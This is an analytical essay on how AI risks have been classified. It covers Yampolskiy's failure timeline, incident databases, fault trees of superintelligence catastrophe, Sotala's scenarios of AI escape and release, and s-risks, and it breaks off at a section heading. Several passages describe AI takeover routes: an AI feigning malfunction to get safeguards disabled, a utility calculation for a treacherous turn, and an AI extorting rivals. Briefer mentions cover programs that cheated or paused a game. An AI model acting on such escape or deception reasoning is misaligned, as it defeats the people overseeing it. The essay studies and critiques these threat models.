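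He concluded that people would at best get a system that was probably safe, and that confinement or safety engineering would only delay the problems. He saw no practical way to enforce a ban on AGI, but he believed that narrow AI could provide most of the benefits. That made it important to distinguish narrow projects from ones that might produce AGI, and he called how to do so an open problem.

The paper introduces its list of failures with a warning that people who cannot learn from history will repeat it. It later argues that nobody will be able to learn from the most important failure, so the list can help prevent that failure only if small failures resemble it in some way.

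### Whether everything fails eventually

To support his first step, Yampolskiy gave a long list of broken safeguards, from picked locks to hijacked aeroplanes. He then proposed a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", that every security system will eventually fail, and added, "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." No observation could refute this claim, because a system that still works may fail later. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the same idea as the "Fundamental Thesis of Security", which is a better name because the 2016 paper contains no proof.

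The claim is correct if the risk of failure never falls. A system with a 1 percent chance of failing each year, independently of other years, has a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of failing at least once in 300 years. But if engineers start at 1 percent and halve the risk every year, the system has only about a 2 percent chance of ever failing. Few real systems improve that steadily, and new versions of software introduce new faults. Still, whether failure is certain depends on how fast the risk falls, and a list of past failures is not enough to determine that.

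The step also covers failures that hardly matter. Yampolskiy's predictions from it included joke-writing software that is sometimes not funny, sarcasm detectors that misjudge sincere remarks, and a Mars robot that falls into a crater. These are safe predictions because almost any tool sometimes does its job badly.

### More failures or more reports

Ten of the sixteen cases date from 2015 and 2016, and Yampolskiy described the trend as exponential. The list cannot support this because it includes only the first failure of each kind and leaves out how often each kind recurs. Recent cases are also easier for a collector and his friends to remember. Yampolskiy repeated the claim in Mind Matters' *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually* (2020), where the list had grown to twenty, but the latest case was still from 2016. An exponential trend should have produced many more cases after 2016,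 so the length of the list depended at least partly on how long he kept collecting.

The cases also do not become steadily more serious. Two of the later ones involve deaths, but the false alarm of 1983 might have started a nuclear war, and one case from 2016 is only a lost game of Go.

A larger problem is that the list doesn't count how many AI systems were in use or how often people used them. If use grows a hundredfold and failures grow tenfold, newspapers report ten times as many failures even though each use is a tenth as likely to fail. Yampolskiy could reply that the total matters more than the rate if a single failure is enough to wipe out humanity. That is reasonable, but only for failures that could do so, and we can't estimate their number from a list in which none did.

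### Failures that ability cures and failures that it makes worse

The third step treats AGI as a "superset" of all narrow systems. By definition, an AGI can do everything they can, but two systems can do the same task in different ways and fail for different reasons. A person and a pocket calculator can both multiply, but only the calculator fails when its battery runs out. An AGI that drives a car would not necessarily have the weaknesses of today's driving software.

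More ability would have prevented some of these failures but not others. The assistant that called its user Ambulance understood too little English, and language models now have little trouble with such a sentence. More ability would also have helped the General Problem Solver. It would not have fixed the program that learned to cheat or the one that paused its game, because a more capable program can find more ways to cheat. These last two cases resemble the literal wishes and smiley faces in the earlier lists. A few of Yampolskiy's examples therefore provide most of his evidence about AGI, but a timeline gives them no more prominence than the rest.

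Later data are consistent with this distinction. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies reported incidents using categories that Slattery and colleagues developed partly from Yampolskiy's matrix. The share it attributes to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, while the share that people caused intentionally has risen. These are only shares, so a large increase in deliberate fakes could produce the same pattern even if capability failures were becoming more common.

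The last step, that one failure could be enough, rests on confusing failing at a task with failing to be safe. A superintelligence could tell a bad joke without hurting anybody. For one failure to be fatal, the AI must have enough power to do irreparable damage, and people must be unable to stop it in time. Yampolskiy pointed out that people remain dangerous even though they have human values and have been subject to millennia of laws, education and punishment. Yet civilisation has survived billions of unsafe people, mainly because each of them has limited power. None of the sixteen cases helps to answer the takeoff questions of whether an AI would gain much more power and whether it would do so too quickly for anyone to respond.

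### What the list does prove

The list is best defended as a response to the "AI risk deniers", who doubted that such dangers would ever appear in real systems. One genuine case is enough to show that a kind of failure is possible, so it doesn't matter that Yampolskiy chose the cases informally or that the list doesn't count the systems that didn't fail. By 2016 nobody could reasonably say that AI systems misinterpreted their goals only in thought experiments.

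This defence supports less of Yampolskiy's case than he wanted. The list proves that AI failures are real, but catastrophic failures remained hypothetical, so his critics could accept every entry and still doubt that AI would threaten humanity. The list was more useful as the start of a record of AI failures, which other people soon continued.

### From a timeline to databases

The AI Incident Database, which went public in 2020, grew directly out of this work. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, Yampolskiy and another collector, Olsson, supplied the first links. A research assistant, Sam Yoon, took search terms from those links, read the promising results on the first three pages of Google, and left out cases that were hypothetical, academic or harmless.

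*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) contains the database's current rules. An incident must be a specific event in which an AI system helped to cause harm or nearly did so. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A near miss counts if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power is a near miss, but one that detects the problem and shuts itself down usually is not.

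Several entries on the 2016 timeline would fail this test, including the lost game of Go. The cheating program of 1982, one of the entries most relevant to AGI, would also fail if it did no harm outside research. The handbook normally excludes errors that stay inside testing and treats a demonstrated weakness as an "issue" until it hurts someone. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explained that a backlog of issues had already formed by 2022. The rule keeps speculation out, but under it an AI that deceived its testers without harming anyone would probably not count as an incident.

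The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a bigger, largely automated collection. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service gathers more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the events that involve AI. An event is an incident if AI directly or indirectly led to harm, and a hazard if AI could plausibly lead to harm.

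| | 2016 timeline | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the cases | One researcher | Editors, from public submissions and their own searches | Language models, from news reports |
| Harm or a near miss required | No | Yes | Only for incidents, not for hazards |
| Deliberate misuse | Excluded | Included | Included |
| Size | 16 cases | Incident numbers up to 1,697 in late September 2026 | About 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 |

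The hazard category makes the OECD count hard to interpret. In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included entries for Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause human extinction and for a prediction that AI could make asset prices collapse. Using the total to check whether such warnings were coming true would mean counting some of the warnings as evidence.

### What the counts cannot show

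Both collections are growing quickly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents, less than half the number in the database two years later. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported 148 new entries between May and July 2026, up from the 108 that Atherton had reported for the three months to January. The OECD monitor contained about 17,048 entries in mid-September and gained roughly 33 a day up to early December, about twenty times the database's pace from May to July. Both projects cover the same world, so differences in their rules and in how much news each can process must explain much of that gap.

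Atherton warns against reading the entries as a measure of how often harm occurs. At least fifteen of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because he noticed reports of faked election videos there and decided to work backwards through the local press. These entries record cases that foreign media had mostly ignored, but they don't show that Kosovo is unusually dangerous. The handbook also warns that wealthy countries, famous companies and reports in English are probably overrepresented, and that a lack of records from a country or industry doesn't mean nothing happened there.

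In January 2026, OECD researchers reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their rate, relative to all the AI-related events the OECD's monitor detected, was stable (OECD 2026). By December, according to the monitor's own page, incidents had fallen as a share of AI news. This counts against a simple reading of Yampolskiy's second step, because growing coverage of AI could explain much of the increase. But a share of the news is a poor substitute for a failure rate, because a year with many product launches and investment deals would make AI look safer.

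Aviation has a much better measure of safety. The AI Incident Database notes that air travel deaths, adjusted for the distance passengers fly, have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The law requires American airlines to report accidents, and investigators determine the causes. AI has no comparable system. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes critics' complaint that news reports of AI failures contain too little detail to help developers avoid repeating mistakes, even though this was supposed to be a main reason for collecting the reports.

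The balance between accident and intent also depends on who collected the cases. In an early set of 100 classified incidents from the AI Incident Database, 72 were labelled as accidents and only 4 as deliberate or expected. Some of that imbalance may come from Yampolskiy's timeline, which excluded deliberate harm and supplied some of the database's first links. Of 346 incidents recorded for 2025, 179 involved deepfakes, according to an analysis reported by TechRound. Misuse has almost certainly grown, but we cannot calculate by how much from these two figures.

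Many failures never become public. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior by their models, according to an Axios report that Parekh (2026) discussed in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*. Marcus (2026) pointed out in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* that most were not known to have caused real-world harm. The database's rules would therefore exclude most of them even if the companies published the details.

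Gradual harms are missing for another reason. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* rates the severity of incidents one at a time, and acknowledges that this misses damage that builds up over many events, such as the loss of jobs to AI. Competition between companies is just as hard to record, because it can enter the database only through a product that hurts someone, and the entry will normally describe the product rather than the competition.

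## 2016 to 2018: mapping many routes to catastrophe instead of one story

Incident databases record harm that has already happened, so anyone who wants to prevent a first AI catastrophe has to imagine how it could happen. Most early writers described one scenario, in which a superintelligence escapes and takes over the world. Critics answered that every step in it was doubtful, and that rejecting any one step was enough to reject the whole argument. Sotala replied in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) that any of several routes could lead to disaster by itself, so people who wanted to control AI would have to block all of them.

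To make this reply convincing, someone had to write down which events must happen together and which can replace one another, and engineers already had a method for doing that.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with an accident, the "top event", and works down to its causes. Logic gates connect each event to the ones below it. An AND gate means all the lower events must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

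For example, a fire catches a family asleep only if a fire starts AND the smoke alarm fails. The fire might start in the kitchen OR in the wiring, and the alarm might fail because its battery is dead OR because somebody switched it off. Suppose that on a given night the kitchen has a 2 percent chance of catching fire and the wiring 1 percent, while the battery has a 10 percent chance of being dead and the switch a 5 percent chance of being off. If all four are independent, an OR gate gives 1 minus the chance that nothing below it happens:

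- Fire: 1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = 2.98 percent
- Alarm failure: 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5 percent

An AND gate multiplies the probabilities of its inputs, so the chance of both is about 0.43 percent. Engineers also look for the smallest combinations of causes that would produce the accident. This tree has four such combinations, including a kitchen fire with a dead battery.

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), fault trees come from the nuclear industry. The paper also describes event trees, which run in the opposite direction, from a first failure to its possible consequences.

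### Barrett and Baum's tree

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree whose top event is a major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage. An AND gate connects the catastrophe to six conditions, all of which must hold for it to occur.

| Condition | Why it might not hold |
|---|---|
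| AI can reach superintelligence by improving itself | This may be physically impossible, or people may be unable to start the process |
| Somebody builds a "seed AI" that can start improving itself | Review boards might stop the riskiest projects |
| Containment fails | Limits on its growth, confinement or other AIs might stop it |
| People fail to make its goals safe | The designers might succeed |
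| It does not make its own goals safe | Some writers expect very intelligent minds to become cooperative |
| Nothing deters it | A threat might work, though Bostrom thinks nothing could deter such an AI |

At this level, the tree still lists the steps of a single story, and the alternative routes appear further down. If each of the six conditions had an independent 80 percent chance of being met, the catastrophe would have a 26 percent chance. At 50 percent each, it would have a 1.6 percent chance.

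A seed AI could be a copy of a human brain, a new design or something else. To copy a brain, engineers would have to scan it, turn the scan into a digital map and run the map as a simulation. A new design might be an AGI, perhaps one that emerges from a network such as the internet. It might also be a program that is worse than people at most things but excellent at AI research, or a system based partly on the brain. Language models have no branch of their own and would go under AGI or "other".

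The containment branch covers two defences, limiting the takeoff and containing the finished superintelligence. A takeoff could be hard or soft, and either could result from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. Once a superintelligence exists, its makers might use no containment, or the AI might escape, for example by pretending to malfunction until somebody disables the safeguards.

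Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if either defence fails, but their restatement requires both to fail. If the limits on takeoff have a 50 percent chance of failing and the later containment 20 percent, the chance that containment fails overall is 60 percent with an OR gate and 10 percent with an AND gate. The AND gate fits their definition of containment better, because an AI has to get past both defences to gain a decisive advantage.

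The branch on goals is the most detailed. Designers might try to prove mathematically, before launch, that the AI's goals will stay safe. They might instead train it with rewards and punishments while it grows, as parents raise a child, or do something else. Each approach could fail because nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the engineers implement it badly, an adversary interferes or something else happens. Each failure could come before or during takeoff, which makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 events at the bottom of the branch. Wrong theory and bad implementation closely resemble Yudkowsky's philosophical and technical failures. The branch also covers malice through the adversary, who might be a disloyal engineer or a competing team.

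A separate diagram lists safeguards that designers could build in before takeoff: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction, and any other safeguards. Barrett and Baum did not know whether an AI would need all of these or just one, so they drew a gate marked "AND/OR?". If each safeguard had an independent 50 percent chance of failing and one working safeguard were enough, the AI would have about a 6 percent chance of being unsafe, because all four would have to fail. If the AI needed all four, the chance would be about 94 percent. Better estimates for the individual safeguards would be of little use until someone determines which gate is right.

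Unlike Yampolskiy's matrix, the tree also includes remedies. Barrett and Baum attached five: review boards, safety research, human enhancement, confinement, and AIs that police other AIs. They attached human enhancement only to the soft takeoff branch, because enhanced humans might keep up with a soft takeoff but a hard one would be too fast for them.

The tree contains no probabilities, because Barrett and Baum thought estimating them properly would take much more research. Its top event excludes disasters caused by an AI that never achieves a decisive advantage, as well as a superintelligence that rules the world but treats people well. Barrett and Baum adopted the second exclusion as a starting point for analysis, without endorsing it.

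### Catastrophe without superintelligence

Sotala aimed to widen the tree in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), a book chapter later published in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024). He asked how an AI could become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and largely left the question of its values to Barrett and Baum.

An AI might kill most of humanity and destroy itself in the process. This would be a catastrophe even though the AI would never have dominated the world, and so would not have had a decisive strategic advantage. Sotala's lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, covers this case. He again counts a risk as catastrophic at ten million or more deaths.

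An AI does not have to be superintelligent to cause a catastrophe. It needs only what Sotala calls crucial capabilities, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. Excelling in one or two areas might be enough, which answers critics who say that no machine will excel in every dimension of intelligence. The ability required depends on the world's defences, so better vaccines could make the same AI less dangerous. Some catastrophes need no superhuman ability. The Soviet Union could produce 90 to 100 tonnes of modified smallpox virus a year, and Sotala's explanation for why nobody has caused such a catastrophe is the values of the people in key positions.

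He also considered when an AI would turn against people. In a simple model that he takes from Carl Shulman, a rational AI attacks if

*P* × *U*(success) + (1 − *P*) × *U*(failure) > *U*(cooperation),

where *P* is the chance that the attack succeeds and *U* is the value the AI expects from each outcome. Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and continued cooperation 10. It attacks once its chance of success exceeds 10 percent. If it learns that a rival AI will soon take over, cooperation may be worth only 2, and it attacks at anything above 2 percent. A treacherous turn could therefore come from a weak AI that expects to lose. An AI that values living people has more to lose from a destructive attack and would need a better chance.

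### Reasons to release an AI

The single story assumes that the AI's makers want to keep it confined. Sotala gives five reasons why they might let it go:

- **Profit or competition.** Human approval takes time and costs money. Armed forces have a further reason to remove people, because an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its pilot. The risk of a large loss may not stop companies. Knight Capital lost $440 million through faulty trading software in 2012, but automated trading continued.
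- **Crime or terrorism.** In the United States, a person can set up a company, put a program in charge and resign. The legal scholar LoPucki argued that if the program then chose to commit crimes, prosecutors might be able to charge its maker only with recklessness.
- **Ethics or philosophy.** A designer might think of the AI almost as a child and believe that it deserves freedom.
- **Confidence.** The makers might think that the AI is too weak to do harm, or that its values are good.
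- **Desperation.** A dying person might release a dangerous AI if it offered even a small chance of survival.

An AI can take control even without leaving confinement. If a company's AI adviser has never been wrong, employees may follow its advice because they are afraid to risk their jobs by ignoring it.

### How many scenarios

Sotala summarised the chapter in a table of options, from which a reader can assemble scenarios by choosing one option for each question.

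| Question | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| How great is the AI's advantage? | Decisive; major | 2 |
| How capable is it before it stops cooperating? | Slightly; highly | 2 |
| Where does its power come from? | Spare hardware that can run many copies; ever faster hardware; ever better AI design; a group of AIs that outgrows humanity; biological warfare; cyberwarfare; social manipulation; another crucial capability; a gradual shift of power from people | 9 |
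| How does it become free to act? | Escape by manipulating people; escape through a technical weakness; release for profit, for crime, on ethical grounds or in desperation; release because it seems weak; release because its values seem good; control from within confinement | 9 |
| How many AIs are there? | One; several | 2 |

This gives 2 × 2 × 9 × 9 × 2 = 648 combinations. The total depends on limiting the second question to two answers, whereas Sotala allowed anything from very low to very high capability. The classic takeover is only two of these combinations, one for each way of escaping.

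In one of his four examples, "the wars of the desperate AIs", many groups build AIs that are not yet very capable and do not share human values. Each AI suspects that another is stronger, so it attacks while it still has some chance. People eventually contain them all, but only after catastrophic damage. In "the gradual takeover", companies, governments and individuals hand more and more work to AI. Upgrades turn some systems into general AIs, which end up making all the decisions. People know this is risky, but too much depends on the systems, which also provide great benefits for the time being.

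The total is not a count of separate dangers. Some combinations make little sense, such as a single AI whose power comes from trading with other AIs. Others overlap, because spare hardware can help an AI improve its own design, and a better design can free more hardware. Sotala's table is mainly useful for getting readers to consider combinations that the usual story leaves out. Turchin and Denkenberger, who sorted catastrophes by the AI's stage of development, arrived at several dozen scenarios.

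### Adding routes and multiplying steps

If five routes to disaster each have a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 23 percent, but only if the routes are independent. If they overlap completely, so that all of them occur whenever one does, it is 5 percent. Real routes probably fall in between. For example, there might be a 10 percent chance of a reckless race between developers, with each route having a 41 percent chance if the race happens and a 1 percent chance if it does not. Each route still has a 5 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one occurs is about 14 percent.

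A common cause has the opposite effect on a chain of steps. Five independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance, have a 33 percent chance of all happening, but that rises to 80 percent if the same cause produces them all. Someone who overlooks the common cause will therefore overestimate the danger from a list of routes and underestimate the danger from a chain.

Sotala's routes explain how an AI could become able to cause a catastrophe, but in the cases he analyses, the AI must also have a reason to do something that harms people. If the chance that any AI would have such a reason were only 20 percent, the total chance of these scenarios could not exceed 20 percent, however many routes he added.

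In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of six premises. According to the summary in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), the first is that it will become possible and affordable to build AI with advanced capabilities. Later premises concern whether misaligned AIs will seek power, whether they will permanently disempower humanity, and whether this would be an existential catastrophe. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses Carlsmith's argument as an example of a conjunctive model, in which several conditions must all hold.

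Splitting an argument into many steps can make a risk seem smaller than it is. Someone who is reluctant to give any claim more than 90 percent can give six steps a combined probability of at most 53 percent. If each step is divided in two, the limit falls to 28 percent, although the risk itself hasn't changed. Carlsmith knew that his framing might influence him, so he also tried a version with three premises, which implied a risk of about 5 percent. He doubted that this removed the bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. Using low and high estimates for the premises, he got results from about 1 to 40 percent.

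These figures cover only catastrophes that centre on misaligned AIs seeking power. Carlsmith excluded others, such as those in which AI gives the wrong people too much power. A reader who treats the figures as the total risk from AI makes the mistake that Sotala warned against.

Long lists of routes can exaggerate a risk, just as long chains can understate it. Someone who gave each of the 648 combinations a seemingly negligible chance of 0.1 percent, and treated them as separate scenarios, would get a total of 65 percent. Few people can tell whether an unfamiliar scenario has a chance of 0.1 percent or 0.001 percent, and the second figure would make the total 0.65 percent.

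### Missing branches

A classification can also mislead by what it leaves out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes 1978 experiments with a fault tree for a car that will not start. One group of students saw a tree with six causes and a branch for "all other problems", and estimated how many of every hundred failures belonged to each branch. Two more groups saw trees with three of the causes missing. Their estimates for "other" should have exceeded the first group's by the total that group had given to the missing causes. Professional mechanics averaging about 15 years' experience did the same task.

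| Group | Missing causes | Share given to "other" | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics did better than the students but still gave "other" less than half the expected share. In a second study, people who saw a tree with missing branches also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. The expected shares come from people who saw the full tree, so the experiments measure how consistent people are and do not compare their answers with real breakdowns.

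Later research supports the main finding. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still did not fully correct for the missing branches. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) attributes the effect mainly to the difficulty of thinking of causes the tree omits. The 1978 paper, reprinted in 2012 as *Fault Trees*, also found that a cause seemed more important when the researchers split it into two branches. How someone draws a tree can therefore push estimates in either direction.

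Barrett and Baum's tree has "other" branches in most places where one might be needed. That makes it more complete in principle, but the experiments suggest that readers will give those branches too little weight. The problem is probably worse for AI than for cars, because mechanics can remember breakdowns that the diagram omits, and there has been no catastrophe caused by a superintelligence to remember.

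### Harms that build up

Fault trees work best for events that either happen or do not. They are less suited to a catastrophe that builds up from smaller harms. Some recent writers call this an accumulative risk, in contrast to the decisive risk of a sudden takeover. One version is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as they leave more of the economy and government to AI. Sotala's gradual takeover and Alexander's automated economy describe much the same process.

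Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explores an accumulative catastrophe that does not need a power-hungry AI. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that AIs do not pursue limitless goals like the paperclip maker's. In his scenario, AI causes several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment. These harms make one another worse, so their combined damage exceeds the sum of their separate effects and eventually causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to deserve attention, and he deliberately concentrates on how things could go badly.

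Neither an AND gate nor an OR gate represents this well. Suppose five harms each have an independent 30 percent chance of occurring. The chance of at least one is 83 percent, and the chance of all five is 0.2 percent. If society could survive any two but not three, the chance of catastrophe would be 16 percent. But harms that worsen one another are not independent, and a yes-or-no diagram does not record how severe each one is. The result also depends on how we count the harms. Bales acknowledges that one could treat disinformation spread on Monday and on Tuesday as separate harms, and says that the divisions have to be natural and useful, which excludes silly cases but still leaves room for disagreement about others.

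*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) covers six risks: sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, cyberattacks, environmental damage, geopolitical conflict, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chin cites Barrett and Baum's tree but uses a simpler sequence of hazard, event and consequence. For weapons, the hazard is an AI model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a harmful agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A flowchart fills in the steps between them so that safety measures can target a particular step.

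Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions:

- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful
- whether people, AI or both cause it
- whether it involves one agent or several
- whether its causes form a simple line or interact
- whether it affects outsiders
- whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of one, such as political unrest after mass unemployment

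This avoids some of the overlaps in older schemes. Intent and interacting causes are separate dimensions, so a risk can be both accidental and structural. But the labels still require judgement. Chin classes the effects of weapons of mass destruction as "internalized", meaning they fall mainly on those directly involved, although most victims of an engineered disease would have had nothing to do with its release.

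Chin's flowcharts are not meant to estimate probabilities, so that work, which Barrett and Baum left for later, remains largely undone. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds that existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use for setting limits on risk or choosing between safeguards. For example, a flowchart can show a government where better monitoring of AI users and better protection against disease would each help, but not which would save more lives if it can afford only one.

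## 2017 and 2018: outcomes worse than extinction

Some writers sorted AI risks by outcome because they thought an AI that kept people alive in misery could be worse than one that killed them. Comparing safeguards by how many lives they save leaves out this possibility, because it assumes that death is the worst thing that can happen. The label "escape" would cover both an AI that escaped and killed everybody and one that escaped in the same way but created trillions of suffering minds, hiding the difference that mattered most to these writers.

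The usual definition of s-risks, as risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, comes from *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017). Sotala and Gloor worked at the Foundational Research Institute in Berlin, now the Center on Long-Term Risk.

### Fates worse than death

Bostrom's 2002 grid of risks had only two intensities, endurable and terminal. His 2013 version allowed for a worse one, "hellish", but he gave no examples. Sotala and Gloor gave the examples of extended torture followed by death for one person and a "global hellscape" for everyone.

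As evidence that some lives are worse than death, they cited a survey of seriously ill hospital patients. Most considered it worse than death to be incontinent, to depend on a feeding tube or to be unable to get out of bed. People often misjudge conditions they have only imagined, but some who live with severe illness choose euthanasia where the law allows it, which supports the claim about individuals. To extend the claim to a civilisation, we also have to decide whether one person's happiness can make up for another's misery, and people disagree about that.

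Sotala and Gloor distinguished three kinds of outcome. If 10²⁰ minds are alive at once and one in a thousand is in agony, that is an astronomical suffering outcome, even though the other 99.9 percent may be happy. If most lives at some point in time are mainly unhappy, it is a net suffering outcome. If unhappy lives outnumber happy ones across all of time, it is a pan-generational net suffering outcome. For example, a civilisation might have equally many people in each of ten centuries, with 60 percent of them miserable in the first century and 10 percent in each of the other nine. It has a net suffering outcome during the first century, but not a pan-generational one, because only 15 percent of its people are miserable overall.

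An s-risk therefore need not be worse than extinction. Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, might accept the agony of one mind in a thousand in exchange for a much larger number of happy lives, but someone who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for torture would not. Both would want to avoid pan-generational net suffering.

The worst s-risks are also existential risks, because permanent suffering on a vast scale would destroy humanity's potential. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, include s-risks under broader definitions of existential risk but write mostly about extinction. Turchin and Denkenberger left s-risks out of their 2018 classification.

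The omission can affect the choice of strategy. Bostrom rejected the "maximin" rule, under which we choose the action with the best worst case. He reasoned that extinction could happen whatever we did, so following the rule would mean having a party while we still could. Sotala and Gloor replied that extinction isn't the worst case. If a global hell is possible, following the rule means trying to prevent it.

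### How AI could cause or prevent mass suffering

Sotala and Gloor divided their scenarios by whether a superintelligence would prevent suffering or cause it. A well-designed one might protect us from the destructive competition that Bostrom described in 2002. In his 2014 book, Bostrom added that anxious minds might be more productive than happy ones. An economy of minds copied into computers could then fill with workers who wish they had never been born. The economist Robin Hanson expected workers in such an economy to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor objected that this depends on profit and well-being happening to coincide.

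Cruel people could also do more harm with better technology. They might keep criminals alive indefinitely to punish them, or play games full of conscious characters who exist only to be hurt. A superintelligence in control of the world could forbid both.

A badly designed superintelligence could itself cause suffering in three ways:

- **Suffering subroutines.** Evolution uses pain to guide behavior, so an AI might build worker programs that feel pain if that was the easiest way to control them. Even an AI with the goals of a classical utilitarian might do so. One estimate by Bostrom puts the cost of delay in settling space at 10¹⁴ potential lives per second. By that figure, a year spent designing painless workers would cost about 3 × 10²¹ lives.
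- **Mind crime.** To Bostrom's idea of conscious simulations that an AI uses for research, Sotala and Gloor added minds that it creates in order to blackmail somebody. They also imagined makers who tell the AI to give every living person a planet or galaxy and let them do what they like there. Some of those people would be cruel.
- **Flawed realization.** The AI learns human values nearly correctly, but with a flaw that spoils the result. For example, it might give too much weight to old beliefs. Some Victorians opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams, which they considered worse than the pain.

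Flawed realization implies that an AI with nearly correct values could be worse than one with completely alien values. An AI that only makes paperclips has no particular reason to make people miserable. But an AI with a full description of what people value also has the information to work out what they would hate most, and reversing one sign could make it pursue that instead. In 2017 Yudkowsky suggested never giving an AI a complete description of human values, so that no such reversal could produce a fate worse than death.

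Sotala and Gloor proposed fallback goals, simpler aims that take over if the main goal fails a safety check. The obvious choice, reducing suffering, could backfire if several superintelligences exist, because a rival could threaten to create suffering unless the AI gave in. Sotala and Gloor still expected most work on aligning AI with human values to reduce s-risks too.

### Baumann's typology

S-risks also needed to be classified by cause, because knowing the outcome is not enough to know what to prevent. *A typology of s-risks* (Tobias Baumann, 2018) provided such a classification, with three types.

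*Incidental* s-risks arise when suffering is a by-product of something else. Those responsible don't care about the suffering, or would prefer to avoid it but will not make the sacrifices needed to do so. Baumann's examples involve production, research and entertainment. Factory farming illustrates production, since cheap meat currently requires animals to suffer. It does not count as an s-risk, because Baumann requires suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's.

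*Agential* s-risks arise when somebody causes suffering intentionally. The motive might be sadism, hatred of another group or revenge. The suffering might also be part of a threat, as when one side in an escalating war tries to force the other to yield. Baumann thought malevolent leaders would make such risks worse.

*Natural* s-risks arise without a powerful agent causing them. Wild animals suffer from hunger, disease and predators, and if life like this existed on many planets, the total suffering could be astronomical. If people spread wild animals to other planets, the suffering would count as an incidental s-risk instead. Baumann worried less about natural s-risks because we have seen no sign of life elsewhere.

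The invented cases below apply both his types and the 2019 triad to AI.

| Case | Type of s-risk | 2019 triad |
|---|---|---|
| Companies train programs that feel pain because it is cheaper, and any company that stops loses its customers | Incidental | Structure |
| An AI with badly specified goals builds a workforce that suffers | Incidental | Accident |
| A dictator orders an AI to torment copies of his opponents' minds | Agential | Misuse |
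| An AI, against its makers' wishes, threatens to torture simulated people unless a rival AI gives up territory | Agential | Accident |
| An AI exploring space finds planets full of suffering animals and leaves them alone | Natural | None |
| A company sells a war game with conscious characters | Incidental or agential | Misuse or structure |

The war game fits two types because its owners and players may have different motives. Baumann lists violent entertainment as incidental, while Sotala and Gloor discuss such games under cruelty. If the company wants money and the players assume that the characters feel nothing, the suffering is incidental. If a player knows that the characters suffer and enjoys it, the same suffering is agential. The remedies also differ, because characters that cannot feel pain would satisfy the players who assumed they felt nothing, but not a player who enjoys their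 suffering.

Threats by an AI fit poorly into the accident, misuse and structure scheme. The makers did not intend the threat, so it meets the definition of an accident, but that label groups planned extortion with software bugs. If the owners had told the AI to win the territory by any means, the same threat would look more like misuse. Baumann's type is "agential" in both cases because it depends on the AI's intent, which neither the 2019 scheme nor Yampolskiy's matrix records. But classifying a threat as "agential" does not show whether to restrain the owner or redesign the AI.

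Incidental s-risks similarly span the accident and structure categories. The companies in the first case get the behavior they paid for, so nothing has gone wrong from their point of view. Better engineering would help only if painless programs became as cheap as ones that feel pain, or if a law required every company to use painless ones.

The accident, misuse and structure scheme does not cover the suffering animals, because it classifies harms to which AI contributes, and here the AI only fails to help. This is a reasonable limit for a classification of AI risk. It matters only to people who, like Sotala and Gloor, also see superintelligence as a possible remedy for suffering.

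### How likely, and by whose definition

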